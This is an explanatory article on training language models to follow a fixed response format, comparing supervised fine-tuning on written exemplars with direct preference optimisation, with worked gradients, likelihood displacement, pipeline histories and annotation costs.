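# Training a language model to follow a response format: written exemplars versus preference optimisation

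## What it means to train a model to a response format

A response format is a fixed structure for a language model's answers, such as the same named fields in the same order for every question. Developers want one when another program has to read the answers, or when people need to find a given piece of information in the same place every time. They can ask for the format in the prompt or train the model to produce it. The two main training methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates complete answers that people have written in the format, and preference optimisation, in which it learns from people's choices of the better of two answers. The standard way to train an AI assistant has long combined both.

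### How a model produces a structured answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Learning" may be one token, or "learn" and "-ing" may be two. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. This goes on until the sampling step picks a special token that marks the end. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of these steps:

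$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $m$ tokens, $y_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $y_{<j}$ is all the response tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula treats format and content the same way, so a field label and a date are both just tokens to predict. But each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so a label already in the response changes the probabilities of whatever follows.

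An invented example will make this concrete. Suppose a factory wants an assistant that answers questions from a maintenance log, always in four fields: Answer, Source line, Not established, and Confidence. A plan of this kind is a template. It fixes the names and order of the fields and leaves their content to the model. The log contains these entries:

| Line | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 March | Pump P-4: new shaft seal. Slight vibration on restart. |
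| 19 | 17 March | Pump P-4: vibration over limit, pump stopped. Bearing on order. |
| 23 | 21 March | Pump P-4: new bearing in, pump running. |

A technician asks why pump P-4 stopped on 17 March. The structure of the answer is whatever someone could check without opening the log, such as whether all four labels appear in order and whether the Source line field contains a number. Checking the content requires the log. If the model puts 23 in the Source line field when the evidence is on another line, the answer follows the format but cites the wrong line. Structure and content are not entirely separate, since a field called "Not established" pushes the model to mention gaps in the evidence that it might otherwise have left out.

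### What people supply

An exemplar is a complete response, written or edited by a person, that the model trains to imitate. Papers often call it a demonstration. For the technician's question, an exemplar could read:

```
Answer: The pump stopped because its vibration went over the limit.
Source line: 19
Not established: The cause of the vibration. The log records a
  bearing order but no inspection.
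Confidence: High
```

A comparison is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better; another common name is a preference pair. In the usual arrangement the model writes both responses and the annotator only chooses:

| Field | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Vibration over the limit led to the stop. | A worn bearing stopped the pump. |
| Source line | 19 | 19 |
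| Not established | Why the pump was vibrating. | Nothing. |
| Confidence | High | High |

No log entry gives a worn bearing as the cause, although including it makes the rejected response look more informative. Both responses follow the template, so the annotator is judging only their content. In another pair, one response might omit a field.

### What the training minimises

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, raises the probability of each token of an exemplar. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

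$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}$ is the collection of exemplars, each a prompt $x$ with its written response $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that collection, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the loss contains one term for every token. If the model gives "19" a probability of 0.6 after "Source line:", that token contributes $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.11.

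Zeng and colleagues show that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance, between the writers' distribution of answers and the model's. A model that achieves a low loss covers the whole range of what the writers did, including habits the developer did not want. If half the writers put "None" in the "Not established" field and half leave it blank, a well-fitted model will sometimes do one and sometimes the other.

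Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

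$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the collection of comparisons. In each one, $y_w$ is the preferred response (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally as it stood after SFT, so each fraction measures how much more or less probable a response has become since DPO began. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

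At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and every pair has a loss of $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about 0.69, however good or bad its responses are. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training moves the preferred response's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected one's to −3, the difference is 5, the value inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the loss drops to about 0.47. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between them, even though the preferred response is now less probable than it was at the start. The SFT loss on the preferred response would have risen in that case, because it depends only on that response's probability.

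The formula comes out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, on the assumption that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. They then train the language model by trial and error to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference. That problem has an exact solution: multiply each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divide by $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses. The sum is far too expensive to compute. However, if one solves for the reward instead, the result is

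$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What is left is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. Comparisons can thus train the language model directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues also worked out that each pair pushes on the parameters in proportion to how wrongly the model currently ranks it. A cruder version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

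Two further techniques need no human comparisons. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains the model on its own attempts, which a program scores. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues used it in *Olmo 3* (2025) for instructions with explicit constraints. A set of functions tests each response, and the reward is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. For the log assistant, a program could easily confirm that the four labels appear in order and that the cited line exists. Checking whether line 19 supports the answer is harder, because the program would need a reference answer or some other test of meaning.

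Constrained decoding enforces a format without training, so the model's parameters don't change. During generation, software blocks every token that would break the format, and the sampling step picks from the rest. For example, the software might permit only digits after "Source line:". This can guarantee the structure but not the correct line number, since 19 and 23 both consist of digits.

### Annotation and objective are separate choices

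It is common to speak of "exemplars versus DPO", as though the kind of data settled the kind of training. It does not. What people supply is one decision and the loss that training minimises is another, and researchers have tried all four combinations:

| | Imitation loss (SFT) | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People supply exemplars | Imitate the exemplar | Favour the exemplar over the model's own attempt |
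| People supply comparisons | Imitate the preferred response and discard the other | Favour the preferred response over the rejected one |

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with training on an SFT loss, which they called Preferred-FT. For summarising Reddit posts, both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human comparisons. Preferred-FT, which imitated only the winning summaries, did not significantly improve the model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time. Since the annotations were the same, the difference comes from the objective, including its use of the rejected summaries.

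Exemplars can also be used in a preference objective. The best-known method is SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) formally describes SPIN as minimising the DPO loss with the exemplar as winner and a response from the model's previous version as loser, so nobody has to judge the pairs. The previous version also serves as the reference model, and the cycle repeats with each new version. For the log assistant, the technician's exemplar would be $y_w$ and the model's own unaided answer would be $y_l$.

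The exemplars limit how far SPIN can improve a model, because training converges when the model's distribution matches theirs. Training can also become unstable before that point, which *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attributes to the objective itself. This happens because the objective's two terms cancel when the model's attempt is identical to the exemplar, leaving the loss the same for any parameters.

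A small experiment in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) compared demonstrations with preference comparisons from the same person. The paper's method, DITTO, trains a model by ranking the person's demonstrations above the model's own outputs. DITTO with four demonstrations beat DPO with 500 comparisons when the untuned model had written the pairs. None of those outputs were close to what the person wanted, so choosing between them could not teach the model to produce it. The person was one of the paper's authors, and each win rate is based on 20 sampled pairs, so the result does not show that four demonstrations are generally worth 500 comparisons.

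The clearest example comes from Ettinger and colleagues, although no person wrote any of the responses in it. They took a model that had already gone through SFT on long reasoning traces and found that more SFT, on traces from the larger model Qwen3 32B, made it worse. They then paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, and trained with DPO. This improved the model on a range of benchmarks, so the larger model's responses were useful as the preferred half of each pair even though training the model to imitate them had not helped.

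*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared SFT on written responses with DPO on preference pairs. For each task, both sets of data came from people or both came from models, but the type of annotation still changed along with the training objective. This is a realistic comparison for a developer with money to spend, but it cannot by itself show whether the annotation or the objective produced the result.

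### From InstructGPT to current pipelines

The sequence of imitation followed by preference training became familiar through InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a procedure previously used for summarisation to general requests. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. For a further set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT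 model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The trained models also followed explicit constraints in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often.

A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how far imitation alone could go. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 curated examples: 750 from online forums and how-to articles, 200 that they wrote themselves, and 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were diverse and the responses uniform in style. Human judges rated the model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in its initial training and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people.

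The LIMA paper's appendix reports that an early version of the model could not reliably follow requests for a specified structure. After training with six more examples that had formatting constraints, including a product page with set headings, the model could write a marketing plan under the headings a user requested, even though its training data contained no marketing plans. The evidence comes from a handful of test questions, with no success rate, and the prompts spelled out the structure. It suggests that a few exemplars can teach a model to follow a requested format, which is a weaker result than teaching it to use one particular format unprompted.

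DPO appeared in the same month as LIMA, May 2023, and made preference training much simpler to run. Since then SFT has still come first, but the later stages have multiplied. Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly checkable rewards. The Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) goes through DPO after the checkable rewards, and its smaller version has a final stage of training on a published charter of values. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages that begin with SFT and end with RLHF, which its developers reserve for open-ended quality that no program can verify. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained without human preferences. Every prompt in its reinforcement learning had a programmatic check, so the developers saw no reason to train a reward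 model and accept its noise.

Several recent pipelines add on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places this stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses it to combine twelve specialist models into one, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also uses several teachers. According to *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), the method is attractive because it gives a signal on every token, as SFT does, but on the model's own text, and needs no verifier or preference annotation. Exemplars have also changed since Ouyang's contractors wrote theirs by hand. Other models generated most of the responses in Olmo 3's reasoning data.

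When these developers mention format, they tend to assign it to SFT. *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists task formatting among the targets of that stage, and the *Rufus-Air* team wants SFT to handle basic formatting so that reinforcement learning can be used for other goals. Olmo 3's scores fit this division less neatly. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. The DPO data was meant to improve reasoning, so the small dip is weak evidence about preference training for format. The gain after reinforcement learning is easier to interpret because that stage rewarded the model for meeting constraints of the same kind.

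## Deciding what exemplars and comparisons can each teach

Developers who use SFT to teach formatting rely on the fact that an exemplar contains the whole format, while a comparison teaches a format only when one response follows it and the other does not. Comparisons are often better for teaching qualities such as clarity or good judgement about what to leave out, because people can recognise the better of two answers more easily than they can write the best one.

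### The case for exemplars

A technician who writes one answer to the pump question sets the four labels, their order, the length of each entry and where the answer stops. SFT trains the model on every token in that answer. A comparison records only which of two answers the annotator chose, and the annotator doesn't have to say which words decided it.

An exemplar also works even if the model is very unlikely to produce it, whereas comparisons usually depend on what the model writes. Suppose the model opens with the heading "Answer:" one time in a hundred, and annotators compare pairs of its answers. The chance that exactly one answer in a pair has the heading is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so about 98 of every 100 judgements give no information about whether to use it. If the model used the heading half the time, half the pairs would differ, which is the most that random pairing can give.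 A developer could instead have people write the preferred answers, but that means paying for exemplars. This calculation is consistent with the finding (see the next section) that DPO without prior SFT fails to teach a format.

### The case for comparisons

People cannot always write down what makes an answer good. The maintenance log, for example, does not record why the bearing wore out, who fitted it or what the pump was carrying, but listing every such gap in the "Not established" field would make the entry useless. An experienced engineer might struggle to state a rule for which gaps belong there and still choose quickly between two drafts. Relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which Rafailov and colleagues gave as a reason for the turn to preference data. However, raters may also favour an answer because it looks well organised.

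A model trained on exemplars copies the writers' mistakes along with their habits, and the training can even make a capable model worse. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short worked solutions from a public maths dataset, and its score on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 84.8 to 70.4. Fine-tuning on long solutions from a reasoning model instead raised the score to 89.2.

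Comparisons can target the model's own mistakes. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to label patient messages and scientific text in JSON, a machine-readable text format of named fields. After SFT, they counted which labels each model confused. They then built rejected answers by replacing a correct label with one the model tended to choose wrongly, and mixed these with ambiguous cases chosen by experts. Using expert-chosen rejected answers instead of this mixture lowered F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and spurious labels, by an average of 0.75 points on the messages and 1.26 on the scientific text. The differences are small, but they favour rejected answers based partly on the model's own errors.

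A rejected response also gives the model something to move away from, which an exemplar cannot do. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO into a part that raises preferred responses and a part that lowers rejected ones. On data like the training set, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final behaviour. On unfamiliar data, the negative part had the larger effect later in training, which may help to explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. However, standard DPO penalises every token of a rejected response alike, whichever token caused the rejection (*GAW-PO*, 2026). If an answer is rejected for one wrong line number, DPO therefore pushes down its correct labels as well, and only the matching labels in the preferred answer offset this.

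### Matters of degree and matters of fact

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested when training on comparisons works better than training on good examples alone, using models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. From pairs of good and bad responses, one model learned to imitate the good response and another learned to score it above the bad one. The researchers then measured how well each model could pick out good responses to new prompts.

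Preference models did much better than imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as ranking summaries, but the two methods performed about equally where a response is either right or wrong, as when a Python function passes or fails its tests. Askell and colleagues argued that the results differed because imitation on ranked data must either train on only the best responses, which leaves few examples, or copy mediocre ones. They noted that other researchers had found different results in mathematics with far less training data, and suggested that their own imitation baseline was unusually strong because the models had already been trained on a great deal of Python.

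These tests measured how well models score responses, so they leave open whether preference training improves what a model writes. Later work on generated text shows a similar pattern. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat imitation of the same winning summaries, and summary quality is a matter of degree. The labels in Fodeh and colleagues' tasks are closer to right or wrong, and there standard DPO gave little benefit to models that had already gone through SFT. On the broad labels for patient messages, F1 fell for four of the six models, with changes ranging from −5.10 to +3.37 points.

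The log assistant's response either has the four labels in the right order or it doesn't, but its "Not established" entry can be more or less useful. Askell and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to use comparisons for the entries and to expect little from them on the labels.

### One heading token under each loss

The formulas for the two losses give a more exact account. Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for every token, called a logit. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, its probability is

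$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training adjusts each logit according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that logit rises. When the gradient is negative, raising the logit lowers the loss, so training raises it. For an exemplar token $t$, the SFT loss is $-\log p_t$ and its gradient on $z_t$ is $p_t - 1$. If the model gives the heading "Answer:" a probability of 0.01, the gradient is −0.99.

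The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. At the start $\Delta$ is 0, so $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is one half. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor in front of the bracket is −0.05. Suppose the preferred response opens with "Answer:" and the rejected one opens with "The". The preferred response contributes −0.05 × 0.99 to the gradient on the heading's logit, and the rejected response contributes another −0.05 × 0.01, because lowering "The" helps every other token a little. The total is −0.05. The logit of "The" receives +0.05, and the contributions to all other logits cancel.

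| Probability of the heading | SFT gradient on its logit | DPO gradient at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.05 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The top row does not mean SFT learns the heading twenty times faster. Optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which largely removes any uniform difference in scale. Developers also choose a separate learning rate for each stage.

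The pattern down the columns matters more. SFT pushes hard on tokens the model has yet to learn, and less as it learns them. DPO starts with the same push whether the model almost never or almost always writes the heading, and that push fades as the model gets better at ranking the pair as a whole. If the rest of the two responses brings $\Delta$ to 50, the factor falls from 0.05 to about 0.0007, so training on that pair almost stops even if the heading is still improbable.

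### Labels that appear in both responses

In the log assistant's comparison about the worn bearing, both responses opened with "Answer:". The DPO loss subtracts one response's log-probability from the other's, so the heading's contribution cancels. Training could raise the heading's probability from 0.01 to 0.99 without changing the loss on this pair. Fodeh and colleagues show that the same cancellation occurs for every token before the two responses first differ. They add that if SFT has left the model unsure of those tokens, standard DPO does not directly help it learn them.

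Comparisons teach a template only when one answer follows it more closely than the other. A thousand comparisons between answers that both follow the template can improve the entries, but they don't directly train the model to write the opening label.

Later labels, such as "Source line:", also appear in both responses but follow different text in each, so their probabilities differ between the responses and the cancellation is only partial. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analysed responses that are identical except for one token in the middle. They assumed that the shared ending is at least as probable after the preferred token as after the rejected one. Under that assumption, one DPO step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged, raises the probability of the preferred token, and lowers the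 probabilities of the shared tokens after it.

To estimate the size of the effect with their formula, suppose that only two tokens are possible at each later position, and that each token of a shared label has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.8 in the rejected one. The log-probability of each label token in the preferred response then falls by 0.02 units, where one unit is the differing token's gain if the two alternatives started out equally probable. Fifty such label tokens cancel that gain. If SFT has already raised the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.98, the fall is 0.0002 units per token, a hundred times smaller. Running SFT before DPO therefore teaches the labels and also reduces how much DPO lowers their probability.

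Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, using a task that resembles a short template. The model had to report the sentiment of a tweet, and the preferred and rejected responses differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". DPO raised the preferred response's probability when the response was that single word, but lowered it when the word "sentiment" followed. The drop was larger with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement".

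In Fodeh and colleagues' experiments, preference training on structured answers worked well once it included a good deal of imitation. Tokens that determined a scored label, quotation or link made up only about 20% of the answers for patient messages and 13% for scientific text. The rest was mostly punctuation and field names. To address this, the researchers added an SFT-style loss on any preferred token whose probability dropped below a threshold, normally 0.87. With this loss, F1 on the broad message labels rose above the SFT baseline for all six models, by 1.28 to 6.57 points. When they lowered the threshold to 0.25, so the loss applied to far fewer tokens, average F1 on the messages fell by 18.3 points.

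### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The falling probability in the tweet experiment is an example of likelihood displacement, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define in *Unintentional Unalignment* as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. This can happen under DPO because its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

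Displacement is common and persistent. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on held-out test data as well as in training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

Razin and colleagues produced it in about the simplest setting possible, with one prompt and two one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In the gradient calculation above, the preferred token's logit always goes up, and Yuan and colleagues' theorem for one-token responses also predicts a rise. Both results assume that part of the model is fixed or free in a way that it is not in a real network. A logit is the product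 of two vectors, a hidden state that summarises the text so far and an output vector belonging to the token. All tokens share the hidden state, so a change to it that helps one token's logit also changes the others.

The effect shows up in a toy example where three words have the two-number output vectors below. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's, which is (−2, 1) − (−3, 1) = (1, 0).

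| Word | Output vector | Change in logit per unit moved |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 1) | −2 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | −3 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +2 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 1, as the loss requires, but both have fallen relative to "Yes". "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share and leaves a direction that points away from both. In a real model, the output vectors also change during training. Razin and colleagues include that change in their analysis and still find that similar responses tend to displace each other.

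The damage can be serious at full scale. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, but its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. More than 70% of the pairs contrasted one refusal with another.

To find the pairs responsible, they devised a similarity score from the hidden states. If $H^+$ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred response and $H^-$ is the sum over the rejected one, the score is

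$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which grows as two vectors point the same way. On a general chat dataset, higher-scoring subsets produced larger falls in the preferred responses' probability. A plain count of the edits between two responses did not predict the falls. That result conflicts with an earlier explanation by Pal and colleagues, who had blamed pairs that differ by only a few edits. Comparisons between two answers in the same template will often differ by few edits, so a developer should measure the preferred responses' probabilities during training instead of inferring them from how similar the text looks.

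Displacement is often harmless in general chat, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, because a question can have many good answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that maths and reasoning problems have few correct responses, and cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on them. A template is similar, because only the exact label "Source line:" is correct. If probability moves from it to "Source:", a program that reads the answer may fail.

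Most remedies add some imitation of the preferred response to the preference loss. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive behaves like DPO unless the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, in which case it adds a penalty. Yuan and colleagues found that methods with an explicit term for the preferred response consistently raised its probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that an added SFT term largely suppressed the decline. Choosing better pairs can work even better. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates further.

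### What the model takes from an exemplar

The arguments so far favour exemplars for teaching structure, but an exemplar can't show structure without also showing content. Li and colleagues tested how much each contributes by corrupting them separately. They started with 4,618 maths solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct final answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these and on a series of corrupted versions. Some versions changed the content by replacing digits with random ones, removing phrases such as "wait", or substituting different solutions with wrong final answers. Others changed the structure by shuffling the reasoning steps, deleting them, or replacing them with steps from other problems.

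| Training data | Average score on four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3, 57.2, 56.1 |
| Steps deleted (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3, 53.5, 49.5 |
| Steps replaced (33%, 67%, 100%) | 63.7, 52.0, 44.5 |

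The first figure is the mean of the paper's four benchmark scores for the original model; its printed average, 56.7, does not match them.

Li and colleagues concluded that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. On this reading, structure takes little training to learn, since a few thousand examples were enough and related runs achieved similar gains by updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters. This is encouraging for a developer with a template, though "structure" here means a coherent order of reasoning steps, which is harder to learn than four labels.

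The contrast is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Damaging a third of the steps lowered scores by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as randomising 70% of the digits. Replacing steps with ones from other problems changes their content as well as their order. The benchmarks are also small. AIME 2024, one of the four, has 30 questions, so a single answer moves its score by 3.3 points. The original model could already do a good deal of mathematics, so it did not need to learn arithmetic from the exemplars. Errors in the exemplars might do more harm to a model that has to learn facts about a particular factory from them.

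A second, more worrying reading is that a model's success in learning a format gives little assurance that its exemplars were right, since solutions that all reached the wrong answer taught the structure almost as well as correct ones. The collapse at 100% random digits also shows that SFT copies content. Some arithmetic suggests why the collapse was so sudden. When 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time at a given position (30% left alone, plus a tenth of the remaining 70% by luck). Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so the correct digit is still the best guess. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common and the training data no longer favours the correct one.

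If that explanation is right, scattered errors in exemplars do limited harm, but the model learns to repeat errors that many exemplars share. For example, it learns to write "Confidence: High" if every technician writes it without thinking, whereas one technician who cites the wrong log line adds noise.

The model trained on shuffled steps developed such a habit, beginning more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It had learned the phrases that go with checking one's work, but not when to use them. A log assistant could likewise learn to write "Not established: Nothing" in the third field whatever the log contains.

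## Pricing the annotation and dividing the budget

Exemplars usually cost more than comparisons, because writing an answer takes longer than choosing between two. The gap narrows, and can close, when several people judge each pair. Raghavendra and colleagues ran the main experiments on dividing a fixed budget between the two. SFT alone did best with fewer than 1,000 examples, while a mixture with more comparisons than exemplars did best with larger budgets. To apply that result, a developer needs a price for each exemplar and each comparison, but the prices researchers usually cite are old and come from simpler work.

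### What annotators do for each item

An engineer who writes an exemplar for the log assistant has to read the technician's question, find the evidence in the log, decide what the log doesn't establish and fill in four fields. Editing a draft from the model saves some typing, but the engineer still has to find the evidence. For a comparison, the engineer reads two finished answers and picks one, which is quick when one is plainly worse. If both cite line 19 and differ only in what they say about a worn bearing, the engineer has to open the log anyway, which takes up much of the time saved.

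Bhatia (2026), in *Post-training an LLM with human data*, gives timings for both kinds of work. Bhatia writes for Prolific, which recruits paid participants, so the article is a vendor's case report. The task was deliberately silly, teaching a model with 8 billion parameters to answer like a helpful pirate. Ten participants rewrote 100 draft answers, at an estimated two minutes and £0.50 per answer. Then 250 people judged 1,000 pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, with five people judging each pair. They took 11 minutes each on average, or 33 seconds per judgement.

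One judgement therefore took about a quarter as long as a rewrite, but five together took longer. Bhatia does not report the pay for judging. At the writing task's rate of £15 an hour, each pair would have cost £0.69, more than an exemplar.

Expert answers can cost far more. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions, which took about two hours each. For one question, biologists had to compare laboratory methods for measuring gene expression and recommend one for a budget of under $50,000. Such an exemplar costs about $200, some 300 times as much as a pirate rewrite. The hourly wage is about five times as high and the writing time sixty times as long, so time explains most of the difference. A developer can learn more about the likely price by timing a few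 people on real questions than by comparing wages.

Annotation time may also cover more than writing the answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, describes a project in which several hundred contractors wrote questions, ideal answers, and then detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

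### Where the usual prices come from

For human annotation, Raghavendra and colleagues cited prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per exemplar and $0.67 per comparison. They described the ratio of exemplar price to comparison price as between 2:1 and 1:1, but their figures give 0.75:1 to 1.5:1. Neither price is a good estimate for a structured answer.

The exemplar price comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which reports cost estimates by the creators of three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another text. An example cost about $0.50 in the first dataset, $0.64 in the second and $1.00 in the third, including validation. Annotators typically wrote one sentence per example, much less than a four-field answer with a source line.

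*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calculated the price of a comparison from Google Cloud's list price for classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, rather than from actual payments. A Reddit post and two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, so one comparison came to about $0.67 (304 × 0.11 / 50). The calculation leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher rates that experts charge.

For comparison, *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a price of ¥6.3, a little under one US dollar, for three annotators to judge a pair. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), participants labelled short TikTok comments for hate speech at £9 an hour, and each label cost $0.083 for about 25 seconds of work. That price is a reasonable lower bound for a judgement that involves very little reading.

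### What experts earn

Advertised pay for expert annotators varies widely. Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026) looked at postings by Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, and found hourly rates from $10 for bilingual work to $150 for finance. Mercor stated an average of $86, but elsewhere puts it above $95. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour. The highest figure is in the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

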